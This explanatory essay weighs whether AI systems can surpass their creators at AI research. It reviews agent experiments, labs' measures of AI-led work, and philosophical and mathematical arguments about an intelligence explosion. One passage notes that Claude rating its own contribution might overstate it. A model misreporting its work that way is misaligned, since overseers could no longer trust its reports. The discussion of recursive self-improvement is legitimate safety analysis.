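Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no score to optimise. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was how to detect when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 each for model use, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

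The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the ones the human teams had started with, but they rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents were weakest at deciding what to do when an idea failed. The agent working on changes in data considered six approaches and abandoned all of them within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents received AI-written reviews that pointed out many of the faults the human reviewers later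 found, but responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Chen and colleagues' successful agents ran on the same model. Their agents received a score after every half-hour experiment, so they always knew whether an idea had helped, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. Chen and colleagues' agents also only needed to beat a researcher's untested idea, which is much easier than producing an original paper that experts would accept, especially when the human teams had spent months on their own papers.

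Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, so these were not unique to Claude. They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Stronger models might get further, but they would have to be much better to turn these rejections into clear acceptances.

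OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a more favourable claim about extended work. In September 2026 the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI bases this claim on its own measurements, and used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

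These results are consistent with the rejected papers. An intern needs a supervisor to define the task and notice when the work has gone wrong, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents did both badly. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Even if OpenAI's claim is entirely correct, its system is useful to its creators but not yet as good as they are at AI research.

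### From one task to a laboratory

An AI can outperform humans at single tasks without being better than a laboratory at research as a whole, partly because each task is a small share of the work. If optimising code takes 5 per cent of the research staff's time, an AI that did it instantly would make research only about 5 per cent faster, not counting any gains from the faster code itself.

The tasks are also not a random sample, because those that can be scored automatically are both the easiest to test an AI on and the easiest for it to learn from. Even many superhuman scores on such tasks give little reason to expect superhuman performance at choosing a research programme. A laboratory also has to coordinate different kinds of work. OpenAI describes a process in which researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and add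 the successful ideas to the main training run. A failure at any stage can delay the others.

Anthropic replies that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, people could spend their time on that small part of the work and leave the rest to Claude. This is a good argument that research will speed up, but it doesn't show that Claude is better than the laboratory, because the people choosing the problems are part of what makes the laboratory productive. People can also become the bottleneck, as Anthropic found when its staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

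### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 an AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. (Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March, which makes little difference.)

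IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If Claude tends to overestimate its own contribution, the separate model may well do the same. A constant bias could hardly explain such a large rise since February, but the 26 per cent figure itself could be fairly inaccurate.

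The index measures how people and AI divide the work, not whether Claude does its share better than Anthropic's staff would or how much faster research goes as a result. If the tasks Claude leads used to take up 26 per cent of the staff's time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Supervision takes some time, so the true gain from those tasks would be smaller, but Claude also saves time on the tasks where it only collaborates. The overall speedup could be modest or large, depending on how much time it saves there.

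Other figures measure activity. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. By its count, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which may achieve much more or much less than a person would in a day. These figures show that AI labour is growing very quickly, as a labour explosion would require, but OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

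### Whether progress has doubled in speed

A more direct test is whether AI is improving faster because AI is doing the research. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic reports no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. A twofold acceleration would mean making as much progress in one year as previously took two.

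This finding is compatible with considerable acceleration. A laboratory going 1.5 times as fast because of AI would remain below the threshold, as would one that doubled its pace for a month and then slowed down. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and thought its argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before being fully automated. METR also found that a survey of model use among Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating such things. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* kept these objections while allowing for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The reviews covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they do not assess the later finding about Opus 5.5.

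The "attributable" condition is also hard to meet. Mythos Preview's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose unusually quickly compared with earlier Claude models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may simply have caught up, or it may have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it could not keep increasing at the same rate. AI may have begun learning general skills that improve its scores on many tasks at once. Or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers about three times as productive, which Todd doubts. Only the last would be evidence of recursive self-improvement, but all four could produce the same rise in scores.

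To separate the effect of AI help from that of extra computing power, a laboratory would need to know what its researchers could have achieved with the same chips and no AI. It could give similar projects to teams with and without AI help, though few researchers would want to spend months on the team without it. It could also estimate how much of each improvement came from extra computing power and how much from better methods, then check whether the methods AI helped to find accounted for the overall improvement.

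In a report for the Elasticity Institute on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) judge the feedback "not currently strong enough". Kirgis and colleagues say the report distinguishes broad AI capabilities from narrow ones, discusses what would follow if only the narrow ones sped up, and calls for more data on how AI compares with human researchers across the full range of their work. The measurements so far fit that distinction well, since AI has improved enormously at optimising a given score but much less clearly at deciding what is worth optimising.

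The words "not currently" matter in that judgement because the share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. A weak loop in 2026 is evidence against an explosion in 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took over the work that people still do.

### What would show that the premise is true

These tests cover only AI research, so none of them directly shows whether a system meets Chalmers's definition of AI+ or Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Showing that would take tests of many other intellectual skills. The table covers the narrower readings.

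| Reading of "better than its creators" | Closest evidence so far | Result that would show it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best AI researcher | Agents beat 28 researchers' untested ideas on scored problems, but experts rejected both of the agents' papers | On many unpublished questions, expert reviewers who don't know which work is the AI's prefer it to that of leading researchers with equal time and computing power |
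| Better than the laboratory that built it | Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and is fully autonomous in none of the areas measured | Without help from the research staff, the AI builds a better successor than they could build in the same time with the same chips |
| Better than the whole field | None | The AI advances the technology faster than all human AI researchers together, without relying on their new discoveries |
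| Better than the rest of civilisation combined | None | The AI keeps pulling ahead even when everyone else pools their research, chips and software |

A fair test of an AI against its laboratory has to let the staff use the tools they already have. The staff who built Opus 5.5 had help from earlier Claude models, so the new model should be compared with the staff and those models together. Beating the staff without any AI would be easier, and it would not show that the new model could improve on what they were able to build with that help.

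A laboratory could reserve a fixed share of its chips for a project that an AI runs alone, give an equal share to a human team using the previous model, and compare the results after several months. No laboratory is likely to take the more drastic step of stopping its researchers' work for a year. Outsiders would need access to the laboratory's records to check the results. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to provide something close to that level of access. Evaluators from several organisations will work inside the company, with access to its systems and data comparable to its employees'.

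## What different objections to the argument establish

Suppose a laboratory ran such a trial, with an AI using one share of the chips and a human team using the other, and the human team won. If the same thing happened in every later trial, the premise that an AI will surpass its creators at AI research would look false. A critic might then argue:

1. If an AI surpasses its creators at AI research, there will be an intelligence explosion.
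2. No AI will surpass its creators at AI research.
3. So there will be no intelligence explosion.

This argument is invalid because both premises could be true and the conclusion false. Logicians call the mistake denying the antecedent (the "if" part of a conditional). If it rains, the street gets wet, but a burst pipe could also wet the street on a night without rain. Similarly, enough copies of an AI at parity with its creators might start an explosion even if no system met the condition in line 1.

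The argument becomes valid if the critic changes line 1 to "there will be an explosion *only if* an AI surpasses its creators." This makes superiority a necessary condition, which is a different claim and needs its own defence. The critic can't cite Good or Chalmers for it, since they argue only that a superior machine would be enough to cause an explosion.

The claim that an intelligence explosion requires an AI better than its creators at AI research is more plausible if an explosion has to end in superintelligence. Some AI would then presumably have to become a better AI researcher than any human, so a critic who showed that none ever will would have a good argument against an explosion. Evidence about the first systems doesn't show this, because a better one could come later.

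Whether an intelligence explosion needs an AI better than its creators also depends on who counts as the creators. A million AI researchers might build a system that is better at AI research than any one of them, but not better than all of them together. The laboratory could then run a million copies of that system to build the next one. If this pattern continues, capability rises with each new system, although none surpasses its creators as a group.

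### Four kinds of objection

Someone who objects to an argument may dispute its logic, the truth of a premise, the evidence for a premise, or the conclusion itself. These kinds of objection differ in what they leave unrefuted.

| Objection | Example | What it leaves standing if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The inference is invalid | Good doesn't explain why a machine that out-designs people could design something better than itself | All the premises, and possibly the conclusion; an extra premise may fill the gap, as Chalmers's did |
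| A premise is false | The gains halve with each generation, so the proportionality thesis fails | The other premises, and possibly the conclusion, since speed or numbers might still produce an explosion |
| A premise lacks support | The comparison between Turing and an average person tells us little about dozens of generations of machines | Possibly both the premise and the conclusion, but this argument gives no good reason to believe them |
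| The conclusion is false | Intelligence has a ceiling just above human level, so there can be no superintelligence | Weaker conclusions, such as a burst of rapid progress that ends at the ceiling |

If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false, even if nobody knows which. A false premise makes an argument unsound, but the conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

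A commenter called antigonus described a common invalid inference under lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the time that a designer with an IQ of *x* needs to build an AI with an IQ of *y*. Two claims are easy to confuse:

- More intelligent designers build any given machine sooner, so *f*(*x*, *y*) falls as *x* rises while *y* stays the same.
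- More intelligent designers surpass themselves sooner, so *f*(*x*, *x* + 1) falls as *x* rises.

An accelerating chain of machines requires each step to take less time than the last, but people often defend only the claim that an AI would be faster than people at building the next AI. For example, people might need ten years to build an AI with an IQ of 180 and a hundred years to build one with an IQ of 190. If the first AI can build the second in twenty years, it is five times as fast as people at the same task, but the second step still takes twice as long as the first. Antigonus thought that Bostrom had confused the two claims in an article on superintelligence. Chalmers's induction avoids the problem because it concerns how good the next machine is and leaves the timing to a separate assumption.

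Antigonus's point shows that the first claim is not a good enough reason to believe the second. It does not show that the second claim is false, and each step might well take less time than the last.

### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose a vase looks red to you. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking it is red, since a white vase would look red too. But it may still be red. This is an undercutting objection. If the potter tells you that she glazed the vase white, you have evidence that it isn't red, which is a rebutting objection. (Pollock called both of these "defeaters". They have nothing to do with Chalmers's defeaters, which prevent intelligent systems from building better ones.)

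Antigonus made much the same distinction between "positive" criticisms, which aim to show that an explosion is unlikely, and "negative" ones, which aim only to undermine the arguments for it. A successful negative criticism moves the probability of an explosion back towards what it was before anyone considered those arguments.

The same evidence can rebut one claim and undercut another. Evidence that the gains shrink from one generation to the next rebuts the proportionality thesis, but it only undercuts the conclusion that there will be an explosion, unless an explosion is impossible without proportionate gains. This is easy to miss when a critic has gathered a lot of evidence against a premise, because even excellent evidence of that kind may do little to show whether the conclusion is true.

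### How strong Thorstad's conclusions are

Thorstad uses both kinds of objection. He argues that Chalmers and Bostrom don't adequately support their assumptions about growth, which is an undercutting objection. He also gives evidence that growth will slow down, which is a rebutting one. In the published version of his paper, Thorstad states his conclusions at several different strengths:

- His reasons for scepticism do not imply that the hypothesis is physically impossible.
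- Its advocates have not yet met their burden of producing strong arguments for it.
- It would be inappropriate at this time to place substantial confidence in it.
- Until its advocates meet that burden, it is appropriate to give it low credence, meaning a low probability.
- Its falsity "should be uncontroversial".

The first of these is a correct disclaimer. Bottlenecks, the end of Moore's law and ideas getting harder to find are reasons to expect slower growth, but they don't show that fast growth would break a law of nature.

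Thorstad supports the claim about the burden of proof well for the two defences he examines, those of Chalmers and Bostrom. But economic models of research offer another defence, which has to be judged separately.

If the other defences of the intelligence explosion hypothesis are no better than this one, it would be a mistake to place substantial confidence in the hypothesis. Someone who gives an explosion a one in ten chance can accept this conclusion without changing that estimate.

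Low credence in the hypothesis is harder to justify, because an argument can fail without its conclusion being improbable. Thorstad argues for it using the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability (its probability before anyone considers the specific evidence for it). He thinks the hypothesis is extraordinary because growth rarely stays so fast for so long.

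His best example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a good reason not to extend a curve indefinitely, but it doesn't show where growth in AI would stop. Population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children, and AI research has no obvious equivalent.

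The evidence that growth will slow is also weaker than Thorstad suggests, because the chip industry's figures would be consistent with accelerating growth if its products did the research. A low probability therefore seems reasonable for an explosion that takes days, but harder to defend for one that takes twenty years.

None of these arguments shows that the hypothesis is uncontroversially false. Thorstad's 2022 working paper cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. More than half gave a weakened form of the explosion argument a probability above 40 per cent. These researchers may be wrong, but Thorstad would need much stronger evidence to show that their view is unreasonable. He calls the hypothesis uncontroversially false in passing, while explaining why he won't dispute the concept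 of general intelligence, and the published version adds "though others may disagree".

Thorstad also changed the wording of his main conclusion. In the abstract of the 2022 paper, he calls the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "implausible". In another version of the abstract, on the Global Priorities Institute's website, they are "scientifically implausible", and in the published paper they are "undersupported". An implausible assumption, by his definition, has a low prior probability, whereas an undersupported one lacks evidence but may be quite likely. He changed "very low credence" to "low credence" as well.

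At least one revision made the paper less cautious. In the introduction to the 2022 version, Thorstad makes the undercutting claim that the case for the hypothesis is "surprisingly thin". The published introduction makes the rebutting claim that the balance of evidence is against the hypothesis.

Readers describe Thorstad's paper differently. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists Thorstad among critics who find the premises undersupported, while *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, refers to the "unlikelihood" of the hypothesis. Both readings have some basis, since Thorstad also writes "improbable" in the published version.

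### The explosions that Thorstad leaves standing

Thorstad argues against a very strong hypothesis, that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. He has good reason to target it, since Chalmers, Loosemore and Goertzel all have very large increases in mind. But an objection to such a large and sustained increase may not apply to a smaller one.

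The strength of the hypothesis depends partly on what "accelerating" means. When a quantity grows from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4, its growth accelerates in absolute terms, because the second increase is larger, but is steady in relative terms, because the quantity doubles each time. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in the absolute sense. Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that increase would take twenty years.

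Twenty years is well within the decades that Chalmers allows. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in his illustration would take just over thirteen years. A critic could prove that intelligence will never grow faster than this and still not refute Chalmers. An objection to the most extreme models would also not rule out the growth that Ord describes, which is faster than exponential but never infinite.

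A smaller explosion could also occur even if Thorstad's objections are right. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. For example, AI capability might increase tenfold in two years, with each generation helping to build the next, and then level off. That rise would be rapid and self-reinforcing, but far smaller than the hypothesis he rejects predicts. In a footnote, he also sets aside various weaker economic claims that he considers contentious but worth taking seriously.

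A labour explosion is also outside the hypothesis as Thorstad defines it, because it doesn't require any AI to become more intelligent. His points about ideas becoming harder to find and about bottlenecks would still count against a labour explosion, but his point that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power would not, since a laboratory with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of the same AI.

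In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to recent critics of the hypothesis. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it and faces less compelling objections. They also defend strong growth directly, using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model.

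These strategies answer different parts of the criticism. Evidence for strong growth would help to meet Thorstad's burden of proof. Retreating to a weaker hypothesis doesn't meet it, because the strong version could still be wrong as he argues, even if he has said little against the weak one. The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* explicitly makes a similar retreat. It grants that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but defends the idea that recursive self-improvement may, within a short time, change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

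A hypothesis can also become too weak to be interesting. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson define their hypothesis in terms of a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. On that definition alone, the hypothesis could come true even if AI contributed very little and people were responsible for the rapid progress. To argue for an intelligence explosion, they also have to show that the progress is self-reinforcing.

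### Benthall's refutation

In *Don't Fear the Reaper: Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument*, Benthall (2015) sets out to refute Bostrom's argument that an AI might make itself superintelligent and destroy humanity. In the abstract he "considers and rejects the possibility of this outcome", which overstates his case, because he says twice in the body of the paper that it is not decisive against the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The subtitle is consistent with that concession, since one can refute an argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

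Benthall begins with Bostrom's equation and supposes that optimisation power and recalcitrance both increase in a straight line with intelligence, *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) ÷ (*cI* + *e*)

The letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* are positive constants. As *I* grows, *b* and *e* matter less, and the growth rate approaches *a*/*c*. Intelligence then rises by the same amount each year, so there is no explosion.

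This shows that an explosion doesn't follow from Bostrom's equation alone. To show that an explosion is unlikely, Benthall would need evidence that recalcitrance rises this quickly. If each additional unit of intelligence takes effort in proportion to *I*, each doubling takes four times as much effort as the last. In the chip industry, each doubling took only about 15 per cent more effort than the one before. The chip figure doesn't refute Benthall's assumption, because transistors are not intelligence. But he supports the assumption only with general considerations, such as that a system will probably find the easy improvements first.

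His other argument has a better logical form than denying the antecedent. He proposes that becoming more intelligent in any area, including self-improvement, partly means getting better at prediction. If so, better prediction is a necessary condition for an explosion, and an AI that can't get much better at prediction by modifying itself can't start an explosion that way.

To find out whether it can, Benthall models the AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which begins with prior probabilities for various hypotheses and updates them as data comes in. It could improve in four ways:

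- It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations were perfect.
- It could calculate faster, until it reached the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better prior probabilities. Benthall rules this out, because a prior is by definition whatever the reasoner hasn't learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to change it.
- It could get better data. He sees no fixed limit here, but the data has to come from outside the system.

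He concludes that changes to an AI's algorithms are not enough for an intelligence explosion, and that the AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

The limits on accuracy and speed don't show this, because an AI might be far from both. The point about priors is also less restrictive than it looks, because a system that designs its successor can try many designs on data it already has and keep the one that predicts best. The successor can then start with better assumptions than its designer did. Even if Benthall is right about all four, his conclusion covers only an AI that works on its own algorithms with fixed hardware and data, and an AI company can supply more of both. Benthall says an explosion would slow if hardware and data became more expensive to find and acquire, but he doesn't show that they will.

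### The two titles of Chollet's essay

Chollet's 2017 essay circulates under two titles. Yudkowsky's reply and an article by Mind Matters (2018), a news site about intelligence, call it "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The Lifeboat Foundation's repost is titled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which is a weaker claim because an implausible explosion could still happen.

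The milder title fits the evidence better. In a passage that Mind Matters quotes, Chollet argues that a single human brain can't design an intelligence greater than itself, because billions of people have lived and none has done so. He calls this "a purely empirical statement". It is an empirical observation that nobody has done it, but Chollet is inferring from this that nobody can. Almost all of those people also lived before computers existed, so very few had any chance of building an AI.

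In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky objects to inferring the limits of AI from the limits of human brains. He asks why the same reasoning wouldn't show that no human can walk on the Moon, given that the smartest chimpanzees failed to build rockets. Giving an argument of the same form with a true premise and a false conclusion is a standard way to show that an inference is invalid. The objection leaves open whether AI systems have limits for some other reason.

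The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with parts of the essay but "in particular not with the title". He accepts Chollet's point that intelligence alone doesn't usually explain why certain people greatly influenced history. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientists use their results to make further progress. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and computer simulations help physicists. He adds that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

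Barak's simulated population reveals a gap in Chollet's argument. Chollet moves from the claim that no AI will be able to develop a greater AI than itself to the claim that AI will keep improving much as it does already. But none of Barak's average humans could build a greater intelligence alone either, and together they would still speed up research. Chollet's inference therefore resembles denying the antecedent. He rules out one way for progress to accelerate and concludes that it won't accelerate. (Barak himself expects the acceleration to continue through better tools, not simulated people.)

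Chollet also claims that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns slow them down. If true, this would directly rebut the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky answers that a graph of world economic output on almost any timescale refutes Chollet's claim. One example of exponential growth is enough to refute a claim about all such systems, but the world economy grows by only a few per cent a year, so it is not an example of an explosion.

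At the beginning of his reply, Yudkowsky writes that even if an intelligence explosion is impossible, people should not accept invalid arguments for that conclusion, because "an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument". The same rule applies to arguments for an explosion, and he acknowledges that he doesn't try to make the whole case for one in his reply.

Someone who accepts everything in Yudkowsky's reply should stop treating Chollet's essay as evidence that an explosion is impossible. They would still need a reason to believe that large gains will continue from one generation of AI to the next, because refuting the essay doesn't show that they will.

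## What it would take to show that an explosion is impossible

To show that an intelligence explosion is possible, a defender needs only one way it could happen. A critic who wants to show that it is impossible has to rule out every way, which takes much more than an undercutting objection to one argument.

### Kinds of impossibility

Something is logically impossible if its existence would imply a contradiction, as a largest whole number would. It is physically impossible if it would break a law of nature, as a spacecraft travelling faster than light would. It is practically impossible if it is logically and physically possible but nobody will ever have the time, money, materials or skill to achieve it.

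Whichever kind the critic has in mind, the proof has to cover every route into the feedback loop. An AI might be a better researcher than its creators, or it might only equal them but work much faster or be cheap enough to run in huge numbers. A proof that no AI can improve its own software would not rule out an AI that designs better chips. The proof also has to cover every growth rate that counts as an explosion. Showing that capability will never be infinite is not enough if it could rise a thousandfold in three years.

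The idea of an explosion is not self-contradictory, since Chalmers's induction and the growth equation both describe one consistently. A logical proof that an explosion is impossible would have to show that it contradicts some mathematical fact about computers. A physical proof would have to show that the laws of nature keep capability, or its rate of growth, too low for an explosion.

To prove that an explosion is impossible in practice, a critic would have to show that some necessary input will stay scarce. One candidate is computing power for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu studied. More chips would ease that shortage, so the critic would also have to show that AI can't speed up chip production enough to matter.

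Most attempts at a proof start from a genuine theorem that nobody disputes. What people dispute is the step from the theorem to AI.

### No free lunch

Chollet's essay cites the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence does not exist. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method does better than random guessing on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. Chollet infers that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and surroundings, and therefore that improving the brain alone cannot increase it without limit.

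In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but not the inference drawn from it. The theorem describes a world like one in which every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely. In that world, even after a thousand heads in a row, the next flip is as likely to be tails as heads, and no predictor can beat guessing. In the real world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row probably has two heads, so predicting heads should beat guessing.

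Because the real world has patterns, some predictors are more general than others. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. The rule starts with no knowledge of the coin and can learn any bias. But if the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated, the rule settles on a one in three chance of heads for every flip, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each flip correctly. The person is the more general predictor, even though neither would beat random guessing on average over all possible sequences.

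*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) supports Yudkowsky's answer. It argues that the real-world problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to that structure.

The theorem is also about average performance on random sequences. Recursive self-improvement requires AI to get better at AI research, which doesn't depend on that average. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) suggests a more relevant use of the theorem. A system searching all possible minds for a better one would never finish, because it would have no information to narrow the search. This seems right about a blind search, but AI researchers start from designs that already work.

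The theorem does show that every learner needs assumptions that fit its world and some experience to learn the details. Yudkowsky agrees, but replies that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot.

### Physical limits

The speed of light, quantum noise and the supply of energy all limit what a computer can do, and the amount of matter in the universe limits how large a computer can be. A fixed stock of chips can also hold only finitely many different programs, so at least one of those programs is the best.

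These facts rule out infinite intelligence. They also rule out exponential growth that lasts for ever, because a civilisation that spreads no faster than light can gain resources only in proportion to the cube of time. But an explosion may need only a few years of rapid growth, and we can know that a limit exists without knowing how far away it is. Yampolskiy, who lists many possible obstacles to self-improving software, concludes that the computational limits are probably very far off. A system that got near them would look superintelligent to us even though it had stopped improving.

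Yudkowsky calls the mistaken inference "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova is not infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it.

Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game rigged against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic events. These limits on what a superintelligence could achieve also apply to people, and they don't prevent an AI from becoming far better than people at AI research.

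To prove from physical limits that an explosion is impossible, a critic would have to estimate where those limits lie and show that the best AI researcher anyone could run on buildable hardware is only a little better than the ones that exist when the loop begins. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) treats the distance to the limits as something to estimate, though Forethought describes the paper as a rough research note.

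### Gödel, Löb and self-trust

Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this by showing that such a system can prove "if *P* is provable here, then *P* is true" only if it can already prove *P*. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that all its own proofs are reliable.

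This causes trouble for an AI that changes its code only after proving that the change is an improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would. Suppose the AI's successor will use the same rules of proof and act on whatever it proves. To approve the successor, the AI has to prove that those rules never lead to a false conclusion, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this about its own rules. The AI could give its successor weaker rules, which it might be able to prove reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

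*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the tiling problem, in which an agent tries to make sure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals. The problem is real, but even agents that insist on proof have ways around it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two ways to construct an endless chain of agents. Each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid the problem.

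More importantly, AI research doesn't require proofs of this kind. A laboratory trains a model, tests it, and keeps it if it does better than the last one. Researchers can't prove that their own reasoning is reliable either, and AI has improved anyway.

A related argument uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. If being very intelligent is such a property, no AI can check every candidate successor for it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result, that an agent with limited resources cannot, in general, certify that it or its successor would perform well across tasks it has never seen. But according to the paper, such an agent may still improve on the tasks it can observe. A laboratory doesn't need a test that works on every possible program, and even an unreliable test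 can guide progress if it favours better systems more often than worse ones.

Löb's theorem is a more serious obstacle to guaranteeing that an AI's distant successors will keep its goals. An AI that refused to change itself without that guarantee might never change, but one willing to take the risk could still change itself.

### Whether a program can create information

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe it is to list the flips.

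If one program writes another, the second can be only slightly more complex than the first, because you can produce the second by running the first. Yampolskiy also reports a result by Matt Mahoney about a chain of self-improving programs. To reproduce the *n*th program, you need only the first program and the number *n*, and writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. So after a million generations the complexity has risen by at most about 20 bits, plus a fixed overhead.

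That would severely limit self-improvement only if complexity measured intelligence, which it doesn't. The record of coin flips is extremely complex and can't do anything. A very short program could play perfect Go by working through every possible continuation and choosing a move that leads to the best result, but it would need far longer than the age of the universe to make its first move. A practical Go program is valuable because it finds good moves quickly, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure speed.

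AlphaGo Zero shows how little the limit matters. An engineer with its training program and the starting value for its random numbers could in principle regenerate the finished player exactly. The player was therefore barely more complex than the training program, yet it was far better at Go.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. This works only if "can't solve" means "can't solve even after changing itself". In the ordinary sense of "can't", a child who can't read can learn to read without contradiction.

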